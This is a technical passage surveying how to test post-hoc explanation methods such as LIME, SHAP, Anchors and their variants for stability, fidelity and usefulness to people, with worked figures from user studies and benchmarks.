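### When the same prompt gets different answers

Language models often sample tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. ContextCite avoids this problem by calculating the probability of one fixed answer, but it explains only that answer. The explanation might have been different if the model had generated another answer.

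With text-only access, random variation affects every query. Suppose repeated answers to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.90 to the original answer, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A similarity of 0.85 in one query after removing a sentence could easily be due to chance. Averaging 25 answers reduces the standard error to 0.01, which is small enough to detect a drop of 0.05. However, leave-one-out on 40 sentences would then take 1,000 queries. A regression on random removals needs fewer repetitions because about half of the probes keep any given sentence and half drop it, which averages out much of the noise. Setting the model to always choose the most probable token removes most of the variation, but the explanation then applies to a setting that people may not use.

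*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) compares distributions of outputs instead of single answers. Its method, gSMILE, extends an earlier variant of LIME called SMILE to language models and to models that edit images from written instructions. gSMILE changes words in the prompt and measures how far the output shifts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. It then fits a linear surrogate to these distances, giving more weight to prompts that are closer in meaning to the original. Each coefficient shows how much a word affects the output, but not how the output changes.

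In principle, comparing distributions of answers separates the effect of a word from random variation. But estimating a distribution requires several answers to each prompt. With only one answer per prompt, the distance between two texts still includes chance differences.

Dehghani reports that gSMILE gives robust attributions that agree with human judgment. She tested it on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, using 30 or 60 changed prompts in several of the tests. But her comparisons of consistency and fidelity between language models each use a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", too little to show how the method performs on ordinary tasks.

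These models are also several generations old. Newer studies often use small open-weight models, which take less computation to query and give access to their probabilities. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) runs MExGen on versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters, and the 2026 study that inserted copies of passages used GPT-2, OPT and Mistral. Larger models may already have learned more of the facts in a document, in which case removing the passage that states a fact would change their answers less often.

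## Testing whether an explanation is stable and accurate

Running LIME twice on the same loan application can produce two different charts. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, identify three sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations: the random choice of probes, settings such as how far the probes spread, and the input being explained, because the method may explain one input well and another poorly. Knab and colleagues add that a reader who sees an explanation change can't tell whether the method or the model is responsible.

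The five checks below help to separate these causes. Their order matters because a later check is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed. For example, if repeated runs of LIME explain the same prediction differently, a difference between LIME and another method means little.

### Step 1: Repeat the run with new random seeds

One way to test stability is to run the method about twenty times on the same instance, changing only the random seed, and compare the leading features. If a different feature comes first in one run out of five on average, there is only a 1% chance that all twenty runs will put the same feature first.

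Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 probes each time. Only three features made the top five in every run. In a separate set of 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature only 61% of the time. Agreement was lower for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. For two patients, it was 37% and 31%.

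If the leading features or their signs change, the usual remedy is to use more probes. For the loan applicant, with all combinations weighted equally, the standard error of each LIME coefficient is about 0.5/√n for n random probes, or 0.05 with 100 probes and 0.007 with 5,000.

S-LIME chooses the number of probes by a statistical test. Lasso adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the top two candidates and accepts the leader only if the gap between their correlations is larger than

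z √(2v/n),

where v is the variance of the gap for a single probe and z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because a repeat run would have its own sampling error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME uses the test's p-value to estimate how many probes would settle the choice, then starts again with that number. With 1,000 probes and a p-value of 0.2, it would ask for about 3,800.

With a limit of 10,000 probes, all 20 runs of S-LIME on the breast cancer case agreed on the top four features. On the sepsis network, the average overlap between top-five lists rose from 0.26 with LIME to 1.00 with S-LIME for one patient, and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 probes there and LIME had only 1,000, so the comparison shows that more probes can make explanations more stable, not that S-LIME is more efficient.

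More probes can't break a true tie, such as the one between "payment delays" and "no other loan" for second place in the loan example. S-LIME would usually keep adding probes until it reached its limit and then pick one. Reporting both would be better.

An explanation method that passes this check for one instance may fail it for another. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of two newsgroup messages that a classifier had sorted into electronics or cryptography. For one message, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run, all of which fit the topic. For the other, most of the chosen words were uninformative.

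### Putting an interval around each attribution

A chart can also show how uncertain each attribution is. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) fit a Bayesian version of the weighted regression that LIME and Kernel SHAP use. The resulting methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, add a 95% credible interval to each attribution. If the intervals for two features overlap substantially, we can't tell from the data which feature matters more.

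Slack and colleagues calculated intervals from 100 probes and checked whether those intervals contained the values obtained from 10,000 probes. Across 13 tests on tabular and image data, BayesLIME's intervals contained these values 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's did 88% to 98% of the time. BayesSHAP's rate was below 90% on both tabular datasets, so its intervals are probably a little too narrow there.

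The same framework estimates how many probes an explanation needs in total:

N = 4s² / [ π̄ (W/1.96)² ],

where s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error in a small first sample, π̄ is the average probe weight, and W is the margin of error wanted on either side of the coefficient. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but its derivation treats W as half the width.) For the loan applicant, s² is 1/16 and all weights are 1, so a margin of 0.05 takes 385 probes. For images of the digit 4, the additional number needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest margin tested and up to 20,000 at tighter ones. A default number of probes will therefore be too small for some instances and wasteful for others. Turner's formula for MES, in contrast, fixes the number before any queries.

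### A stable explanation can still be wrong

With 5,000 probes, the interval for the applicant's payment delays would be about 0.25 ± 0.014, although removing the delays would change the model's output by 1. The narrow interval is accurate only for the delays' coefficient in the best linear fit.

BayesLIME's regression does include a warning, an error term for the mismatch between the surrogate and the model. Slack and colleagues prove that this term doesn't vanish as the number of probes grows. For the loan applicant, its standard deviation settles at 0.25, which a reader needs to know as well as the intervals.

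*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's coefficients for an image settle on fixed values if there are enough probes. The proof does not show whether those values describe the model well. The number of probes it requires grows roughly with the seventh power of the number of image regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by at least 128. The bound from Tan and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of features. Both are upper limits, and far fewer probes may be enough in practice.

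The easiest way to make an explanation stable is to remove the randomness. DLIME, a variant of LIME, fits its surrogate to a cluster of existing training cases instead of random probes, so every run gives the same result. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports that DLIME had a perfect stability score on all eight datasets tested, but its R² ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. Fixing the random seed in ordinary LIME also makes the explanation repeatable without making it more accurate.

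### Step 2: Measure fidelity on fresh probes

A surrogate can fit the probes used to build it but predict new ones badly. Suppose there are 50 features and 60 random probes, and the model's outputs have nothing to do with the features. Least squares would still reach an R² of about 0.85 on those 60 probes, because 50 coefficients can fit most of the noise. On new probes, the R² would be negative, meaning the surrogate would predict worse than guessing the average output every time.

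You can check fidelity by drawing a second set of probes from the same distribution, querying the model, and calculating the surrogate's R² with the same weighting. If the score is high on the old probes and low on the new ones, the surrogate has too many features for the number of probes. If it is low on both, the model is probably not close to linear in that neighbourhood, and a narrower neighbourhood, a rule or a more flexible surrogate may work better.

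An average measure of fit such as R² can miss an error at the instance being explained, so it also helps to change each reported feature on its own and query the model. For the loan applicant, this takes three queries and shows that the coefficient for payment delays is misleading, which can't be seen from the R² of 0.73.

For a rule, fidelity means precision, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of probes needed to estimate it. With n independent probes that satisfy the rule, the chance that the estimate is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

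n = ln(2/0.05) / (2t²).

With 95% confidence, 738 probes are enough to put the estimate within 0.05 of the true precision. Getting within 0.01 takes 18,445 probes. The number of probes needed doesn't depend on how many features the model has.

All 738 probes must meet the rule's conditions. A method like Anchors can generate such probes directly by holding those conditions fixed, but an auditor who draws from the bank's records would need about 7,380 applicants to check a rule with 10% coverage. The probes must also be new, because a search that picks the best of many candidate rules tends to pick one whose estimated precision is too high by luck, and reusing its probes would repeat the error. To check ten rules with the same overall confidence, an auditor needs 1,199 new probes for each.

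An estimate of 0.96 with a margin of error of 0.05 doesn't establish that a rule meets a 0.95 threshold. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the user can either draw more probes or report a lower threshold.

### More flexible surrogates for a poor fit

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree when a linear fit is too crude. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the probes, then converts it into a small neural network with the same splits. It makes each yes/no split gradual and adjusts all the splits together to reduce the weighted error. A reader can still trace the path from the top of the tree to a leaf, though an input near a split partly follows both branches.

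The main tests used a neural network with four hidden layers as the black-box model. Fidelity is R² on the probes around each instance. Stability is the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, where 1 means they all point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
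| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

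The neural tree fits better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, and far better on California housing. It does worse on Ames housing, which has 80 features and a nearly linear fit. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but changes the probes, also beats the neural tree on Ames housing (0.913) and on breast cancer (0.825).

The paper doesn't say whether fidelity was measured on new probes or on those used to fit the surrogates. If the fitting probes were reused, some of the neural tree's lead could come from overfitting, since reuse raises a flexible surrogate's score more than a linear one's.

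The stability scores also overstate how consistent the explanations are. Two explanations can have a cosine similarity near 1 and still rank different features first, if the leading features have similar weights. Linear LIME scores 0.997 here on the breast cancer data, where Zhou and colleagues found that the top feature often changed (though they were explaining a random forest). The paper suggests that lower stability may help by raising the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This seems unconvincing, because someone who runs the method once can't tell whether they got that explanation.

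### Step 3: Change the neighbourhood or the background data

The next test is to rerun the method with a kernel half as wide and one twice as wide, or to draw the replacement values from a different group of applicants. The explanation fails if the order or the signs of the leading features change. Both happen easily. The applicant's payment delays had a LIME coefficient of 0.25 or 0.81 depending on the kernel width, and the Shapley value of "no checking account" fell from 0.42 to 0.03 when nearly everyone in the group supplying the replacement values lacked an account.

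Zhang and colleagues show the effect on artificial data with eight features. A known decision tree uses the first three features to sort the data into six groups, and within each group a different set of three features determines the label. They trained a random forest on this data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group, and recorded the top three features each time.

LIME mostly picked the features that separate the groups, even where other features determined the label. This was clearest in three of the six groups. For a point in one of these three, Zhang and colleagues then drew the probes from a region a tenth as wide, and LIME recovered the three features that matter there. When they replaced the forest with boosted trees, narrowing the region also helped, but LIME still picked one of the features that separate the groups.

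(Taken literally, their formula gives every point the same label, because it adds up three numbers between 0 and 1 and checks whether the sum is at least zero. The published description probably leaves out a step, such as centring the features.)

An explanation can change at this step without being wrong, because the wide neighbourhood shows what distinguishes the groups and the narrow one shows what matters within a group. Whoever writes the explanation should decide which comparison the reader needs, and state the width and the background data used. If nobody can justify one setting over another, the explanation should include only the features that remain important under all reasonable settings.

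The results on the artificial data are also a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their explanations for two high-risk defendants were trustworthy. They were explaining the predictions of a forest trained to imitate the COMPAS risk score, and they trusted the explanations because the features barely changed between runs and were the same for both defendants. But a wide neighbourhood can produce the same leading features for points with different local reasons, as it did on the artificial data. Repeating the test with a narrower neighbourhood would have given better evidence.

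### Step 4: Run the method on a model whose reasons are known

You can test the explanation method by keeping the real columns, background data and settings but replacing the bank's model with a rule you have written yourself. This requires no queries to the real model. The rule should include the kind of behaviour that might cause trouble, such as the "and" and "or" in the loan model. The LIME paper reports a test of this kind, but the test didn't check the sizes or signs of the weights.

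The method fails the test if it misses a feature in the rule, gives weight to a feature outside it, or gets a sign wrong. The next step after a failure is to change the settings until the method recovers the rule, then repeat the first three steps on the real model. If no settings work, another method is needed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the real model may be more complicated than the rule.

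To test an explanation's accuracy, it is important to know which features the model relies on, not just which ones determined the labels in its training data. Zhang and colleagues knew how they had labelled their data, but LIME was explaining a forest that may have learned the pattern imperfectly. In the difficult group where the narrower probes recovered the right features, the forest had evidently learned them. In the other two, the error could have come from either LIME or the forest.

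The answer key needs checking too. Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME directly on the formula

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They list the expected order of importance as x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅. But the slopes at that point are 18.0 for x₃, 11.3 for x₂ and 10.9 for x₁, so x₂ should come second. S-LIME chose the same two leading features in all 20 runs, while LIME's average overlap was 0.82. These scores measure only agreement between runs, so S-LIME would have scored just as well if it had always chosen the wrong second feature.

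### Step 5: Compare with a second method that asks the same question

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists looked for differences in the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. All but one thought the scores weren't directly comparable between methods.

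Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same sign or rank. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed for every type of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to another 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

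Only some of these conflicts are errors. At the bank where 96% of applicants have no checking account, LIME with equal weights ranks having no account first for our applicant, and the Shapley values rank it last. Both calculations are exact, but the two methods measure different things, so feature agreement for the top feature is zero.

Comparing two methods can reveal errors only if both estimate the same quantity. Kernel SHAP can be compared with direct sampling of feature orders, using the same background data, since both estimate Shapley values. LIME can be compared with GLIME-Binomial at a moderate kernel width, where they converge on the same coefficients. If the gap between the two results shrinks as both methods get more probes, it was sampling error. If it persists, the next steps are to check for a difference in settings and then run both methods on the model from step 4. A method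 that explains this known model incorrectly is probably the source of the gap. If both explain it correctly, they may be estimating different quantities after all, and the explanation should state what each one estimates.

Choosing the more plausible of two conflicting explanations is not a good way to resolve the conflict. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first. Both explanations could be correct for different neighbourhoods. If the model does count bankruptcy in an applicant's favour, discarding the second explanation would hide a fault that the bank needs to find.

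*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less. This could give a bank fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong, and someone who can only query a model can't retrain it.

### What a 2026 benchmark measures

Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets, with a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees for each. They explained up to five cases per class that all three models had predicted correctly, and up to five that all three had got wrong. They then grouped the results into ten bands by how well the models performed. The table gives the range of the band averages for the correctly predicted cases:

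| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (1 is best) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The faithfulness estimate changes features and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. Feature ablation calculates its attributions in much the same way, so its high score is partly circular, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. Selectivity removes features in order of importance and tracks the prediction, and the three methods score almost the same on it. LIME's attributions may therefore be poor estimates of how much each feature matters but rank the features about as well as the other methods do.

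Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust of the three methods, although feature ablation had a lower average sensitivity in five of the ten bands. But ablation's maximum sensitivity reached 72.6 in one band, while LIME's never exceeded 2.1.

LIME's high stability and low faithfulness may both come from its settings. The benchmark used a kernel width of 0.1 throughout. At that width, the kernel in the original LIME paper would give a probe at a distance of 0.5 from the instance a weight of about one in 70 billion. With weights that small, the ridge penalty largely determines the coefficients. Pereira and colleagues also suspect the kernel width and limit their criticism of LIME to the settings they tested.

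Kernel SHAP's instability may have a similar cause. It used 200 probes per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. Unless the runs shared a random seed, much of the change attributed to the altered inputs in the benchmark could be sampling noise. Repeating the run on the unaltered input would have revealed any such noise.

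## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can be stable and accurate without helping the person who reads it. People might use an explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases, to notice that the model is faulty, or to make a better decision about the current case. Each use needs its own test because a loan officer, for example, could learn exactly when a model flags applicants and still not know whether those applicants would repay.

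### Predicting what the model will do

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues worked with 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new people. The student did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. Everyone used Anchors on one dataset and LIME on the other. Students answered only when they were very confident and otherwise chose "I don't know". These are the results for the adult income data:

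| Explanations seen | Questions answered (%) | Answers correct (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 54.8 | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 | 28.5 |
| One from Anchors | 43.1 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5 | 89.9 | 37.8 |
| Two from Anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 10.5 |

The 100% comes from only about 56 answers, assuming that half of the students saw each method. Multiplying the first two columns gives the rough share of all questions that students answered correctly, which is 43% with one anchor, 61% with one LIME explanation and 44% with no explanation. So the anchor didn't help students predict more cases correctly, but it did stop them from answering wrongly. After two explanations, LIME had slightly higher precision than anchors and a much higher share of correct answers overall, at about 71% against 54%.

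On the recidivism data, a second LIME explanation reduced the students' precision from 98.1% to 72.9%, while their precision with Anchors stayed above 95%. Many students said that anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, especially when they had to combine several explanations.

The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two pictures. For one picture, LIME made them more confident, raising the share of questions they answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, but their precision fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. Simulated users had also applied LIME's explanations too widely.

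Letting people skip questions favours a method whose rules cover few cases, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made every participant answer every question. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and tested LIME, Anchors and three methods they had built or adapted. The models were neural networks that classified either movie reviews or the adult income data.

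In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's outputs for the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the new inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answers. In the other test, students saw an input with the model's prediction and had to say what the model would predict for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

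On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 70.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which could be due to chance. On movie reviews, neither method raised it by as much as two points. LIME's gain on the income data was the only significant one among the ten combinations of method and data (p = 0.014). It is still only suggestive, because a strict correction for ten comparisons would require p below 0.005.

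Both kinds of explanation failed on one review that the model had rated positive. Students had to predict the model's rating after several words had changed, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it gave no information about a review without that word. LIME gave its five chosen words weights too small to suggest that the changes would reverse the rating, but they did. Only seven of 13 answers were correct.

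Asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't reliably show whether it helps them. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, although it hardly helped with reviews. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students did better on questions where they had rated the explanation highly.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reproduced Hase and Bansal's ranking for the income data (LIME, then Anchors, then no explanation) using a trained algorithm instead of students. However, the algorithm received an explanation of the same case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had avoided this in their first test because LIME's numbers can reveal the answer.

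People without training may find these explanations harder to use. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, trained a language model to describe the pattern in about ten of a classifier's predictions in a sentence. They had 23 crowd workers predict the output of models trained on the income data, before and after seeing explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction improved (% of cases) | Prediction got worse (% of cases) |
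|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15 | 38 |
| Anchors | 19 | 31 |
| MaNtLE's sentences | 46 | 19 |

In the MaNtLE study, LIME and Anchors did more harm than good. LIME worked better in Hase and Bansal's study, possibly because they had trained their students and excluded two who failed a screening test. But the MaNtLE study was small and run by MaNtLE's creators, who had changed how MaNtLE expressed certainty after workers in a pilot study struggled with it.

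### Spotting a faulty model

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments on faulty models when they introduced LIME. In the first experiment, they trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One relied partly on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. They removed many such words before training the other. The classifier that relied on header words was more accurate on newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

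Crowd workers then chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. They saw the two classifiers side by side, with explanations of up to six words for up to six documents. Each of four groups had 100 workers and saw explanations from either LIME or greedy removal, for documents picked either at random or for variety. All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, and LIME did better than greedy removal. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanations helped.

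In the second experiment, workers marked words in LIME's explanations they thought should be irrelevant, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the worse classifier without them. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. This is a practical use of LIME, though the workers might also have found many of the irrelevant words in a plain list of the classifier's most common words.

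In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

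There was no control group here either. Every student saw the same pictures and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME. The change is large enough that LIME probably helped. But relying on snow or the word "Posting" is a fault that almost anyone would recognise once an explanation showed it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice a misleading cue that they have no reason to suspect. They trained image classifiers to rely on cues such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes made it predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

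In their user study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds, and about half of these people had trained a model before. Some heard in advance about possible misleading cues and others didn't. They saw one of three types of explanation or, in the control group, only the predictions. SmoothGrad highlights pixels, TCAV measures how much the model depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the faulty models were:

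| Shown with the predictions | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. The other explanations made people more doubtful than the control group, so calling them "ineffective" is slightly too strong. But some of this doubt extended to the sound model. Without a warning, people who saw influence functions gave it a median rating of 3, while the control group gave it 4.

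These three methods need the model's internals or its training data, so the result doesn't apply directly to LIME. But LIME has a similar problem with images, because its probes only hide parts of the image being explained. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of X-rays, for example, LIME can reveal this only when someone uses it to explain the prediction for an X-ray that has the tag.

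*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal misleading cues that were not already known, and proposes a measure of how well different types of explanation do this. Even if an explanation contains evidence of such a cue, a person must still recognise it as a fault.

### Making better decisions

People who can predict what a model will do don't necessarily make better decisions. An experiment on whether explanations improve decisions needs a group that sees the model's score without an explanation, because otherwise the score itself could be responsible for any improvement. A study by Lundberg and colleagues lacked such a group. It found that five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen with explained predictions than with no predictions.

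Two experiments with fraud analysts, the people for whom Turner designed MES, did include such a group. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with three professional analysts who reviewed transactions for an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then the details with the model's fraud score, and finally both with an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. Some explanations came from LIME, the only one of the three methods tested that treats the model as a black box. The others came from TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP, both made for decision trees.

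Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and several changes:

- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as it does in the analysts' real work, and not 50%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
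- The main measure was revenue lost through wrong decisions, not accuracy.
- Some explanations were placebos that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
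| Transaction only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score made them both faster and more accurate, so there was no lost accuracy to restore. The new measure can't explain this reversal, because both experiments report accuracy and the reversal appears there. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare may have done badly on a sample that was half fraud. This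 is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the cause.

The analysts were most accurate with LIME, but they also lost the most revenue. They blocked fewer legitimate purchases than with the score alone (8% against 12%) but caught less of the fraud (38.7% against 49.3%). In the paper's calculation, a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction and a wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value, whereas accuracy counts both errors equally. An analyst who approved everything would have stopped no fraud but been about 85% accurate, better than any row of the table.

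Neither the explanations nor the placebos changed the revenue lost by a statistically significant amount compared with the score alone. Taken together, the real explanations made the analysts significantly slower. With LIME, analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time, up from 24% with the score alone, but they passed about as many cases to senior colleagues. They recognised the placebos as poor information, yet their decisions were no worse with them.

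Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that people were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the score alone. The results of the two experiments therefore differ mainly on the effect of the score, and neither experiment provides good evidence that explanations improve on it.

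Explanations could still be useful to fraud analysts despite these results. Each condition in the 2022 study included only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. All the results come from the same three people, who saw the conditions in a fixed order and may have improved with practice. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but neither team was testing its own method.

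The results weaken Turner's case for MES, which rests on analysts finding it hard to proceed without an explanation. These analysts managed well with only a score. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive. In the 2021 experiment, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. The analysts might find MES repetitive too, since it explained the whole German credit test set with just four statements.

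The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues in interviews afterwards that the explanations had helped them decide where to look. But they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions.

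## What queries cannot establish about a prediction

A query doesn't show how the model computed its output, what the model does with inputs nobody has submitted, or whether the output is correct. Training or better charts might help people who misread explanations, but these limits would remain even for a reader who made no mistakes.

### How the model computes its answer

A programmer could write the loan model's rule as "A and (B or C)" or as "(A and B) or (A and C)". The second version checks for a missing checking account (A) in two places instead of one. Both versions give the same output for all eight combinations of A, B and C, so no number of queries can reveal which one the bank runs. LIME, MES, Anchors and the Shapley methods would each return the same explanation for both versions.

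This makes no difference to the applicant, because both versions would make the same decision about any given applicant. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works internally, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns how it behaves. Queries can provide only post-hoc interpretation.

A developer who is about to change the model needs the first as well. Suppose the bank decides to treat accounts opened in the past month as if they didn't exist, and a programmer updates only the first check in the second version. That version now passes an applicant with a new account, another loan and no payment delays. The first version, once updated, would flag the same applicant. The bank could not have foreseen this from any explanation produced before the change.

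Two models can also agree on real cases while using different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica had only the scores of past defendants, but someone who could query COMPAS might settle this by submitting the same defendant twice and changing only the race.

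### When retraining changes the reason

If payment delays and reminder letters nearly always occur together, the bank could retrain its model and get one that relies on the letters instead of the delays. The applicant would get the same decision, but for a different reason.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models differ in which features they rely on more. A ranking is faithful if it matches how much the model relies on each feature, stable if equally good models get the same ranking, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. Stability here concerns different trained models, not different random seeds. Suppose one model relies more on the delays and an equally good one relies more on the letter. A faithful and complete ranking must put the delays first for one model and the letter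 first for the other, so it can't be stable.

The imbalance between the attributions of two correlated features depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, the theoretical ratio between the attributions is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. This is about 5 to 1 at a correlation of 0.9, though the formula needed a correction to match experiments. For Lasso, the ratio is infinite, because Lasso can keep one feature and drop the other. For random forests, there is an informal argument that the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

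Reporting a tie or averaging the attributions over many models can restore stability. But an average describes a group of models, and only one of them flagged the applicant. To explain that decision, it seems better to stay faithful to the model the bank used and add that an equally good model might have used the letter.

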